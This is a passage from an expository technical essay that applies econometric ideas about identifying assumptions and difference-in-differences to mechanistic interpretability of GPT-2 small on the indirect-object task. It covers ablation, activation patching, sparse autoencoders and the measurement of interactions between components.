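# Testing the identifying assumptions behind mechanistic decompositions of neural networks

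## What a decomposition claims, and what it has to assume

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains what a trained neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Researchers usually begin by splitting the network into parts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats this split as the first of three steps in reverse engineering; the other two are describing what each part does and checking the description. A mechanistic decomposition names parts of a network and attributes a share of the network's behaviour to each. A typical result is that a particular attention head accounts for a certain amount of the model's preference for the right answer.

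Such a result depends on assumptions as well as measurements. The most common assumption is additivity, which means that the separate effects of the parts sum to their joint effect. Economists have long relied on assumptions of this kind in econometrics, the statistical side of economics, and have developed ways to test them and to report how much a conclusion depends on them. One important difference is that researchers can rerun a neural network with a single part changed, which they can't do with an economy.

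### The example task

One small task recurs throughout this literature. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how a language model continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification ("identification" here is not the statistical term). A simple rule solves it: list the names, strike out any that occurs twice, and give the one that remains.

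Their model was GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter network from 2019. It is tiny compared with current systems, but researchers were still trying out new methods on it in 2026 because they know so much about how it handles this sentence.

Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Across 100,000 prompts of this form, with varying names, places and objects, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher score 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". A decomposition of this behaviour has to specify which parts of the network produce that difference.

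### The residual stream

GPT-2 small first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token gets a vector of 768 numbers, its embedding, which also encodes the token's position. Twelve layers then change these vectors in turn, each in two stages. In the first stage, twelve attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted average of their vectors, and multiplies the result by its own matrix. In the second stage, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

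Each component in either stage adds its output to the vector rather than replacing it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked this out in detail in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Programs usually stack the outputs of a layer's heads and multiply the stack by a single large matrix, which hides the addition. Elhage and colleagues split that matrix into one block per head and showed that the result is the same as running each head separately and adding the outputs. Researchers say that components "read" from the stream and "write" to it, meaning matrix multiplication and addition.

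At the last position, where the model predicts the next token, the final stream is therefore

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{11}\sum_{h=0}^{11} a_{l,h} + \sum_{l=0}^{11} m_l$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$. Layers and heads count from zero, so "head 9.9" is the tenth head of the tenth layer. Leaving aside fixed bias vectors, the sum has 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms.

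This equation is true by construction, because running the network consists of performing these additions. It holds for every prompt, even for an untrained network with random weights. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes the separate contribution vectors as the property on which interpretability of trained transformers generally rests. That is fair, but because random networks share this property, it can't by itself be evidence about how a trained network solves a task.

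### From the sum to a causal claim

The step from the final stream to the scores is nearly linear. To get a token's logit, the model takes the dot product of the stream with a vector that belongs to that token, its unembedding vector. A dot product distributes over a sum, so each of the 157 terms has a dot product of its own. Direct logit attribution credits each component with that number. For the logit difference, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, a component with output $c$ gets the credit

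$$c\cdot(u_{\text{Mary}}-u_{\text{John}})$$

where the two $u$'s are the unembedding vectors. A positive number means that the component wrote in the direction that favours "Mary".

GPT-2 small, however, normalises the stream just before this step, which includes dividing it by its own standard deviation. Definitions of the method often leave this out; *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) writes out the sum "ignoring layer normalization". A researcher can instead hold the standard deviation at its value in a given run, which turns the normalisation into a fixed linear map plus a constant and keeps the accounting exact for that run. The accounting stops being exact once anyone changes a component, because the standard deviation depends on the whole stream.

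A causal claim such as "this head causes this much of the behaviour" compares the actual run with one in which the head's output is different. The equation for the stream describes only the actual run. In the other run, every later component receives a different input and may produce a different output, so the new total may not equal the old total minus the head's term.

Ablation is the simplest way to produce that second run. The researcher replaces a component's output with zeros or an average and lets the rest of the network recompute. Wang and colleagues chose averages because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the usual level of a head's output as if it were a constant. They averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, none of them repeated. This average preserves the information that a head is outputting a name but removes the information about which name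 it is.

Their best-known result shows that the two kinds of number can differ widely. Three heads (9.9, 9.6 and 10.0) had the largest positive direct effects on the logit difference. All three attend strongly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues called them Name Mover Heads. When the researchers ablated all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, did so once the Name Mover Heads were ablated. Wang and colleagues called these Backup Name Mover Heads and selected eight of them.

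So the three heads wrote "Mary" into the stream, but the network hardly needs them to output "Mary". Neither number is the one correct measure of the heads' share. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) predicts from findings like this one that attribution by summing will generally overstate the effect of removing a component.

Direct logit attribution can also understate a head's contribution. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition Heads, contribute mainly by shifting the Name Movers' attention away from "John", the subject. Disrupting that path significantly reduces the logit difference, but direct logit attribution assigns these heads low scores because none of them has a large direct effect.

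### Patching, circuits and learned features

Activation patching makes a narrower change than ablation. The researcher picks a clean prompt and a corrupted one that differs from it in some chosen respect. The corrupted prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which changes the answer to "John". The procedure takes three forward passes, each a single run of the network on a prompt (*PatchLens*, 2026). The first two passes, one on each prompt, supply the activations and the reference outputs. The third repeats one of the prompts with a single activation replaced by the corresponding one from the other prompt.

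The swap can go in either direction. Noising puts a corrupted value into the clean run, and the resulting drop in output is the noising effect. Denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run, and the resulting rise is the denoising effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat noising as a test of what is necessary to keep a behaviour and denoising as a test of what is sufficient to restore it, and they warn that neither result implies the other. They also stress that patching only finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, swapping "Mary" for "John" can't identify the parts of the network that determine that the next word should be a name.

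Patching scores often can't be read as shares of a total effect. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, denoised the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time and reported what fraction of the gap between corrupted and clean output each head recovered. Head 9.9 recovered 1.02 of the gap, head 9.6 recovered 0.32, head 10.0 recovered 0.11, and head 10.7 scored −0.54. These scores can't be shares of a whole, because head 9.9 alone recovers slightly more than the full gap and other heads also have positive scores. The two directions of patching, denoising and noising, also don't agree in general. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace the difference between them to an interaction between the component and the rest of the network.

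A circuit is a subset of components and their connections that researchers hold responsible for a task. The circuit of Wang and colleagues has 26 of the 144 heads, in seven classes, and its main classes carry out the simple rule for solving the task. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before, the S-Inhibition Heads keep attention off it, and the Name Movers copy the name that remains. The usual test of a circuit is faithfulness, meaning how much of the behaviour remains after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. In this test, the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. However, the test left every MLP in place, and when Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% therefore measures the 26 heads working together with MLPs that the circuit does not describe.

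Heads and MLPs are the parts that the architecture supplies, and they may be the wrong ones. Sharkey and colleagues point out that single neurons and single heads often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to learn better parts from data. It is a small second network that takes an activation $x$ and rewrites it, in the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), as

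$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form a dictionary of directions, and the entries of $f(x)$ are the amounts of each direction in $x$. Training rewards an $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and penalises using many directions at once. The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has numbers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) uses a dictionary of 24,576 features for GPT-2 small's 768-number stream.

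This sum is less well founded than the one over components, because it only approximates the activation and a different dictionary might approximate it equally well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats the dictionary's columns as candidate estimates of the model's own feature directions, and equating the two requires further conditions. Results on the example task are mixed. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports that circuits built from such features agree closely with the circuit of heads. Munigety found a feature that is strongly active when "Mary" is the indirect object, and removing it lowered the logit difference by 0.97 on prompts where "Mary" was the answer. But after fifteen such name features were removed at once, the model still got 98% of prompts right. Munigety's dictionary was small (1,024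 features, learned from 2,000 prompts of this one task), so the result may reflect the dictionary as much as the model.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found a clearer negative result. They scored GPT-2 small more strictly than Wang and colleagues had, requiring the very next word to be the right name, and looked for features that separate failures from successes. The strongest was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model nearly always failed on those prompts. If the feature was causing the failures, removing it should have raised accuracy on those prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%.

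### What identification means

In statistics, assumptions identify a quantity when, together with the evidence, they leave only one possible value for it. Identification is separate from precision, because more data will make an estimate more precise, but no amount of it can distinguish between two accounts that predict the same observations.

Wang and colleagues give a toy example in which a model runs two duplicate circuits in parallel and succeeds if either one does. A researcher who ablates everything outside the first circuit finds the behaviour intact, and so does a researcher who ablates everything outside the second. Each has found a perfectly faithful circuit, but each would be wrong to call it *the* mechanism. To single out one circuit, they need something more, such as the assumption that no other route to the output exists, and faithfulness does not test that assumption.

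Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarize the point as "Validation is not identification" and argue that interpretability papers should list their identifying assumptions, as economists do. They audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section for such assumptions, and that eight used a score like faithfulness as a full or partial substitute for stating them. These counts are weak evidence, because Lin and Liu picked the ten papers themselves and used a single coder, and in a follow-up on thirty papers the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and bibliographic details. But the argument doesn't depend on the counts, since the toy case is enough to support it.

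### Difference-in-differences

Economists usually illustrate identifying assumptions with difference-in-differences, one of the most popular ways to estimate a causal effect without an experiment. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain it with Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded and others did not. Comparing the two groups of states after the expansion could mislead, because they may have differed all along. Comparing the expanding states with their own past could also mislead, because insurance coverage may have been changing everywhere. The method combines the two comparisons.

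Renson and Westreich (2025), in *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, give an example in which the risk of an event rises from 0.05 to 0.10 in the untreated group and starts at 0.35 in the treated group. Suppose that the treated group's risk is 0.30 after the treatment.

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untreated group | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Treated group, as observed | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
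| Treated group, had it gone untreated | 0.35 | never observed (0.40 under parallel trends) | +0.05 by assumption |

Comparing the groups after treatment gives 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20, which makes the treatment look harmful. Comparing the treated group with its own past gives −0.05. Difference-in-differences subtracts the untreated group's change from the treated group's change, which gives −0.05 − 0.05 = −0.10.

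That last figure is the effect of the treatment only if the empty cell in the bottom row, the treated group's outcome without treatment, would have been 0.40. Nobody can observe that outcome, because the group was treated. To fill in the cell, we assume parallel trends, meaning that without the treatment both groups would have changed by the same amount, even if they started from very different levels. We also assume that the treatment had no effect before it began, which is why 0.35 appears in both of the lower rows.

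Parallel trends is itself an additivity assumption. Let the average untreated outcome depend on group and period like this:

$$\text{untreated outcome} = 0.05 + 0.30\,[\text{treated group}] + 0.05\,[\text{later period}] + \gamma\,[\text{both}]$$

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Group may shift the outcome, and so may period. The term $\gamma$ is the interaction, the part of their joint effect that the two separate shifts leave out, and parallel trends is the statement that $\gamma = 0$. The four observed averages carry no information about it. With $\gamma = -0.10$ the empty cell would hold 0.30 and the treatment would have done nothing. With $\gamma = +0.05$ it would hold 0.45, and the treatment would have lowered the risk by 0.15. Equal shifts also depend on the choice of scale. Going from 0.05 to 0.10 doubles a risk, whereas going from 0.35 to 0.40 raises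 it by a seventh, so trends that are parallel in differences are not parallel in ratios.

Patching closely resembles this setup. One attention head corresponds to the group, the rest of the network corresponds to the period, and each can be in its clean or its corrupted state. This again gives four cells, and the interaction is again the part of the change that the two separate shifts don't explain. But here a researcher can compute the fourth cell with one more forward pass, so additivity can be measured rather than assumed for one head and one pair of prompts.

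Decomposing a network still requires identifying assumptions. GPT-2 small's 144 heads have $2^{144}$ subsets, more than $10^{43}$, which is too many to ablate. Anyone who scores the heads separately and then makes claims about their joint effect is assuming additivity for the combinations that nobody ran. Claims about prompts outside the test set also go beyond the computed runs. And where heads interact strongly, as the Name Movers and their backups do, another forward pass won't determine how much of the interaction to attribute to each head, because that depends on how a head's share is defined.

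Economists have three practices for handling an assumption like parallel trends. The first is a placebo test, which repeats the analysis where the effect should be absent. For example, *A Fixed-Effects Causal Forest for Staggered Adoption, with an Application to Medicaid* (2026) estimates the "effect" of Medicaid expansion in years before it happened. The second is caution about pretests. Roth and colleagues review the finding that preliminary tests of parallel trends often miss real violations and can distort later estimates. The third is a bounded-violation analysis, which reports which conclusions hold if the assumption fails by no more than a stated amount. In the Medicaid study, the gain in insurance coverage held up under violations five times as large as the largest one seen shortly before expansion. Economists developed all three practices for settings with a cell that nobody could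 observe. The question is which of them carry over, and in what form, to networks in which a forward pass can fill most such cells.

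## Writing down the assumptions and sorting them by how they can be checked

To test an assumption, researchers first have to write it down, which requires specifying the quantity it is about. Papers on neural networks often state neither the assumption nor the quantity.

### Stating the quantity

A study's estimand is the quantity it aims to estimate. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) ask authors to state it without reference to any statistical model, and only then to connect it to data through identification assumptions. Unclear estimands are a problem in medicine as well as in interpretability. In *Eliminating Ambiguous Treatment Effects Using Estimands*, Kahan, Cro and colleagues (2023) complain that most medical studies leave readers to deduce what the reported treatment effect represents.

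"Head 9.9 matters for the task" is ambiguous in the same way. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a form that removes much of the ambiguity:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

Here $X$ is a prompt (or a clean and corrupted pair) drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. The claim is about the average score, $\theta$. For patching, $Y$ is the fraction of the gap between corrupted and clean output that the patch recovers, with negative values set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. Using the formula requires specifying the prompts, the interventions and the score.

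How much the Name Mover Heads appear to matter depends on the estimand. Asiaee restored a circuit of three Name Movers to their clean values in corrupted runs of GPT-2 small and recovered 96% of the gap on average. When Wang and colleagues ablated three Name Movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. These results are compatible because the first is the effect of restoring the heads when the rest of the network has corrupted inputs, and the second is the effect of removing them when their backups can take over.

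Once we have fixed the quantity, we can ask whether the evidence and assumptions identify it, which they may do only partially. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, calls a question partially identified if the mechanisms compatible with both the evidence and the assumptions allow only a bounded or otherwise restricted set of answers. McCormick is writing about scientific discovery from observational data, but the same definition applies to networks.

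### What interpretability papers leave unstated

Lin and Liu coded their ten papers on four questions, and two people later coded thirty papers on the same questions. The last column gives Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement between coders that is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Question | Ten papers, one coder | κ on thirty papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 implicitly; none names an identification strategy | 0.56 |
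| Does the paper state its identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all | 0.26 |
| Does it include a test that could count against the claim? | 0 yes, 3 in part, 7 no | 0.52 |
| Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no | 0.43 |

Both papers that kept scores and assumptions separate were critiques of existing methods. Of the thirty papers, 19 substituted a score for the assumptions if we take the more lenient label wherever the coders disagreed, and 26 did if we take the harsher one.

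The coders agreed least about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, because they disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations count. Lin and Liu take this as further evidence that papers don't state assumptions clearly, but it could just as well mean that the coding rule was vague. When another coder relabelled the thirty papers, agreement with the earlier labels on this question was barely above chance (κ = 0.08).

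Lin and Liu treat a different result as their firmest, that none of the thirty papers had a section on identification assumptions. But the coders hadn't read the main texts, where such a section would appear, so they were almost certain to find none. Only the ten-paper audit, which did search the main texts, is evidence on this point.

The more useful part of their paper lists what each method assumes, which score researchers usually report, and why that score doesn't settle whether the assumptions hold.

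| Method | What it assumes | Usual score | What the score leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | The chosen components cover all causal routes; patching activates no dormant route; the output measure captures the behaviour | Effect of the patch | The effect may run through a dormant or parallel route |
| Sparse autoencoders | The features are the model's own directions, don't split further, stand for one concept each, and leave nothing relevant out | Change in behaviour when a feature is turned up | The feature has some effect but may be the wrong unit |
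| Causal abstraction (matching a network's internals to a simpler causal model) | The match holds under intervention; the search found a real match | How well the two align | The optimiser may have learned a spurious match |
| Probing with ablation (finding where a classifier can read off a concept, then removing it) | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects that concept | Effect of the ablation | A null result may mean that the concept is spread out |

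Lin and Liu propose that conferences add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis, or a finding that would count against it.
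5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

They apply this to Wang and colleagues, whose list of assumptions would be that the circuit covers every route, that patching activates no parallel route, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Their claim that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the worry about parallel routes is too harsh, since Wang and colleagues reported the backup heads and came up with the example of two duplicate circuits. However, Wang and colleagues did not state which conclusions depend on there being no other route.

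Lin and Liu answer three objections. The first is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. They reply that the norm applies only to papers that use causal language, and other authors can describe their results without that language. The second is that formal disclosure is premature. They reply that the norm requires no particular causal framework and only asks authors to state what their interventions already assume. The third is that authors will paste in boilerplate. They reply that reviewers should have guidance on telling substantive statements from perfunctory ones, and they offer templates. This is their weakest reply, because templates make boilerplate easier to write.

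### Matching the claim to the evidence

The reply about engineering assumes that everyone can tell when a paper is using causal language. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its three rungs are association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. If a classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, that shows an association. Overwriting the activations and seeing refusals change shows that the intervention has an effect on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

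In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues gave each claim a rung for its method and a rung for its wording. The wording was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of the claims they could score. These were typically claims from patching studies that used "the circuit" or "encodes". The figure fell to 47.0% when they excluded cases that rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb.

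A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main annotation with human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that 84% needed no correction. Seven language models then relabelled every claim, and the overclaiming rates they found ranged from 34% (DeepSeek V3) to 66% (Mistral Large). Opus 4.5, rerun with a fixed prompt as one of the seven, found a rate of 42%. The choice of annotator therefore affects the overclaiming rate more than the choice between the two coding rules. Agreement on which rung each claim's wording belonged to also fell short of the threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance.

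The rules are also inconsistent. The codebook lists "encodes" on the counterfactual rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. They warn against reading the rates as evidence that the findings are unreliable, and they counted hedged claims at full strength to measure what a hurried reader might take away. "Roughly half" is a fair description of how often wording *could* mislead such a reader, but it shouldn't be taken to mean more than that.

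### Where the variables come from

A disclosure section and a rung on the ladder both presuppose variables, such as a head, a feature, refusal or honesty. These variables are the nodes of the causal graph, so somebody has to choose them before any causal inference can start. The methods of causal inference can't check that choice.

Epidemiologists have argued about this for years. In a paper discussed on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, Hernán and Taubman argue that the question of whether obesity shortens life has no definite answer until someone says how body weight would change, because different ways of changing it may affect mortality differently.

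A claim that some head makes a model truthful has the same problem. Replacing the head's output with an average is a precise intervention, but "truthful" could mean several things, and people choose among them by reading examples and judging whether they fit. Similarly, researchers have used patching to find the layer where a language model "stores" a fact. That could mean, among other things, the layer that patching identifies or the layer that is best to edit. Hase and colleagues found that the first does not predict the second, as *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) recounts.

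Finding the variables with an unsupervised method, such as a sparse autoencoder, still requires judgement, because a researcher chooses the data, the way the inputs are represented, and a constraint such as sparsity or independence. People check whether the constraint is reasonable by looking at its results on cases where they already know what a good answer looks like. Joshi and colleagues point out that if you mix an autoencoder's learned coordinates in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the decoder, the reconstruction is exactly as good as before, so you can't use reconstruction error to decide which coordinates are worth naming.

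I don't think this argument undermines the whole enterprise, and its proponents don't claim that it does. They want researchers to publish the subjective part: a written definition of each variable, a language model that applies it, and a sample of the results that people have checked by hand. Others can then reproduce the variable or dispute it. The argument also applies to some variables much more than others. Measuring the effect of ablating head 9.9 on the logit difference, over a listed set of prompts, involves no judgement about meaning, although choosing to study heads at all and calling this one a "Name Mover" both require judgement.

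### Assumptions that a researcher can compute

Some assumptions are about what the network would do in a run that anyone with the weights can carry out. For example, to test whether two heads interact, a researcher runs the model with both heads intact, with each ablated alone, and with both ablated, then compares the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, so checking them all on one prompt takes about ten thousand runs, which is feasible for a network of that size. The results can matter a good deal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that patching hid some components of the indirect-object circuit and made others look more important than they were, because the components' importance depended on the state of the rest of the network.

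Researchers can check other assumptions computationally once they word them precisely. For example, they can reword the vague claim that "the circuit covers all causal routes" as a prediction that the model will no longer get the listed prompts right if they ablate the circuit and leave everything else in place. If the model still gets them right, there is another route.

Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about counterfactuals than they need to be here. They class "ablating these components would have changed the output for this input" as a counterfactual claim, which requires a model of everything held fixed. That is hard to provide for people or economies, because much of what produced the outcome is hidden. In a network, as Asiaee notes, the input and the intervention fully determine the activations and output. One more run is therefore enough to check the claim. Joshi and colleagues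 are more convincing about uniqueness, since no single run rules out every rival mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the field's usual criteria guarantee a unique explanation.

Computation also covers prompts that nobody has run, provided they come from the same distribution as those in the sample. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound that Asiaee uses requires

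$$n \ge \frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent draws to put the average within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. With both set to 0.05, that is 738 draws, a number the researcher must fix in advance. The bound gives no guarantee for other kinds of prompts.

### Assumptions with testable implications

Researchers can test a feature's label only indirectly, by checking its consequences, because no run of the model directly shows what the feature means. For example, if Moghadasi and Ghaderi's "cryptographic keys" label were right, the feature should be active in a passage about encryption that never uses the word "key", and inactive when somebody leaves the keys at a restaurant. It was active on sentences in which people gave each other "the keys", so the label is at best incomplete.

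Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because other labels may have the same consequences. Joshi and colleagues describe a feature that seems to represent honesty on a set of examples in which the honest texts are also the formal ones. The test would give the same result if the feature represented formality. Only examples in which honesty and formality differ can distinguish the two labels, so a label holds only relative to the examples used to test it. Joshi and colleagues also cite work in which automatic scores for feature descriptions were high even on random structure.

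Failed tests also need careful interpretation, because every such test relies on further assumptions. If a researcher ablates a concept and the model's behaviour doesn't change, the model may not use the concept, or the ablation may have missed part of it.

The assumption that a dictionary contains the model's own features also belongs here. It implies that dictionaries trained on the same data should largely agree, but Lin and Liu cite evidence that they often don't. The assumption that patching activates no dormant route belongs here as well, and Makelov and colleagues showed that it can fail for patches to a subspace.

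### Choices

Some entries on a list of assumptions are decisions about what to ask, so they can't be true or false. They include whether to study heads or features, which prompts to use, what to substitute for an ablated activation and how to score the output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* lists the replacement value, the output measure and the reference distribution as choices that affect results but that authors often leave implicit.

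Measured fidelity can depend heavily on how often activations are swapped. Asiaee took a small network that recognises handwritten digits, kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, and tested whether the reduced network still matched the original when both received some activations from a different image. When each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best reduced network's predictions agreed with the original's 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, they agreed 69% of the time, so neither figure alone describes the reduced network's fidelity. The choice of output measure also mattered under the harsher swaps, where fidelity was 0.67 on one measure and 0.58 on another. Asiaee could not detect a difference between measures under the milder swaps.

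How circuits are compared also matters. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from several versions of one transformer, including some with most weights constrained to zero. They reported either a compact circuit that preserves the model's predictions or a broader graph that includes the surrounding connections. When they compared groups of connections, the overlap between versions was low and sometimes close to a random baseline.

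*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) states its analysis choices as part of its claim. The result covers only 1,280 frozen prompts, and the paper calls a connection necessary only relative to zero ablation and the retained circuit. It also includes a counterexample from outside the prompt set to show the claim's limits.

A choice can still suit a question badly. For example, a test with mild swaps is a poor guide to how a circuit behaves under severe ones. No experiment can show that a choice is correct, but a researcher can compute how much the conclusion changes under a different one, so Asiaee recommends reporting results for a small family of interventions.

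A single assumption can have parts that are checked in different ways. For example, after choosing a replacement value and an output measure, a researcher can compute whether "the effects of these heads add up" holds for the listed prompts. Extending the claim to ordinary text assumes that those prompts are representative, which the researcher can test only by trying other samples.

### Why economists can compute so little

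Economists also make choices and test implications, but they mostly lack assumptions of the computable kind. They can compute facts about the data they have, such as whether the two groups of states had similar insurance coverage before Medicaid expanded. But they can't compute what coverage in the expanding states would have been without the expansion, because each state has only one history. A randomised experiment would make the groups comparable on average, but it still wouldn't show any one state both with and without the expansion.

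More data of the same kind doesn't show which explanation is right. McCormick's example is the nineteenth-century theory that bad air causes disease. Foul places did have more disease, and cleaning them up often improved health, so observers could have recorded many more cases without distinguishing bad air from germs. They needed evidence from cases where bad smells and exposure to microbes didn't occur together.

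A researcher with a network's weights can usually create the separation directly by changing one activation while keeping the prompt and weights fixed. This works for questions about the trained network, but finding out whether GPT-2 small would have developed Name Movers from different training data requires training the network again.

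## Measuring whether component effects add up

Four forward passes are enough to measure how far additivity fails for one component and one pair of prompts. There is one pass for each combination of a clean or corrupted component with a clean or corrupted input to the rest of the network.

### The four passes

Let $Y_{rc}$ be the output, where $r$ is the state of the rest of the network and $c$ is the state of the component, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. $Y_{11}$ and $Y_{00}$ come from ordinary runs on the clean and corrupted prompts. $Y_{10}$ comes from the noising run and $Y_{01}$ from the denoising run. When $r = 1$, the rest of the network runs on the clean prompt, but components after the patch still recompute and can respond to the patch.

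Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran these passes for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts from the indirect-object task. Each corrupted prompt kept the template of the clean one but had three new names, none of them repeated. For head 9.9, the strongest Name Mover, the average effects on the logit difference were:

| | Head 9.9 corrupted | Head 9.9 clean | Gain from a clean head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
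| Rest of network corrupted | $Y_{00}$ | $Y_{01}$ | 2.575 (denoising effect) |
| Rest of network clean | $Y_{10}$ | $Y_{11}$ | 0.294 (noising effect) |

The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect:

$$(Y_{11}-Y_{10})-(Y_{01}-Y_{00}) = 0.294-2.575=-2.281$$

This is a difference-in-differences. A researcher who skipped the noising run and assumed additivity would be filling in a missing cell, as economists do in the Medicaid example, and would predict that corrupting head 9.9 reduces performance by 2.575. When the noising run is included as the fourth pass, the measured reduction is 0.294, so the prediction would have been almost nine times too large.

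Economists attribute the double difference to the treatment because they assume that group and period don't interact. But in patching, no cell receives a further treatment, so the whole double difference is interaction.

Two toy cases show what the sign of the interaction means. If the output is 1 when *either* the component or the rest of the network is clean, and 0 otherwise, then corrupting the component alone has no effect (noising), restoring it alone raises the output by 1 (denoising), and the interaction is −1. If the output is 1 only when *both* are clean, the noising effect is 1, the denoising effect is 0, and the interaction is +1. Head 9.9 is close to the "either" case, which is why Munigety could recover the whole gap by restoring this one head, while Wang and colleagues lost little by ablating it along with the two other Name Movers.

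The 2026 papers call the noising effect the natural indirect effect and the denoising effect the pure indirect effect. Judea Pearl, who introduced the natural indirect effect, defined it in the denoising direction. Because the same name can refer to either effect, readers comparing papers should check which run the researchers patched.

### Where interactions come from

Later components respond to the total in the residual stream, which includes much more than one component's output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the routes around a component its bypass, and every component in a transformer has one.

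Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the corrupted and the clean prompt, $\delta_B$ the change in what the bypass carries, and $\Psi(z)$ the logit difference that the later layers compute from a stream $z$. If $z'$ is the stream on the corrupted prompt, the four passes evaluate $\Psi$ at $z'$, $z'+\delta_M$, $z'+\delta_B$ and $z'+\delta_M+\delta_B$. These points are the corners of a parallelogram. The denoising effect is the change in $\Psi$ along one side, and the noising effect is the change along the opposite side. They can differ only if the slope of $\Psi$ in the direction $\delta_M$ changes between the two sides, which means that $\Psi$ curves. Adding up that change over the whole parallelogram gives

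$$\text{interaction}=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \delta_M^\top\,\nabla^2\Psi(z'+s\,\delta_M+t\,\delta_B)\,\delta_B\;ds\,dt=\delta_M^\top \bar H\,\delta_B$$

where $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and $\bar H$ is its average over the parallelogram $P$. A bound follows directly:

$$|\text{interaction}|\le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_{z\in P}\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

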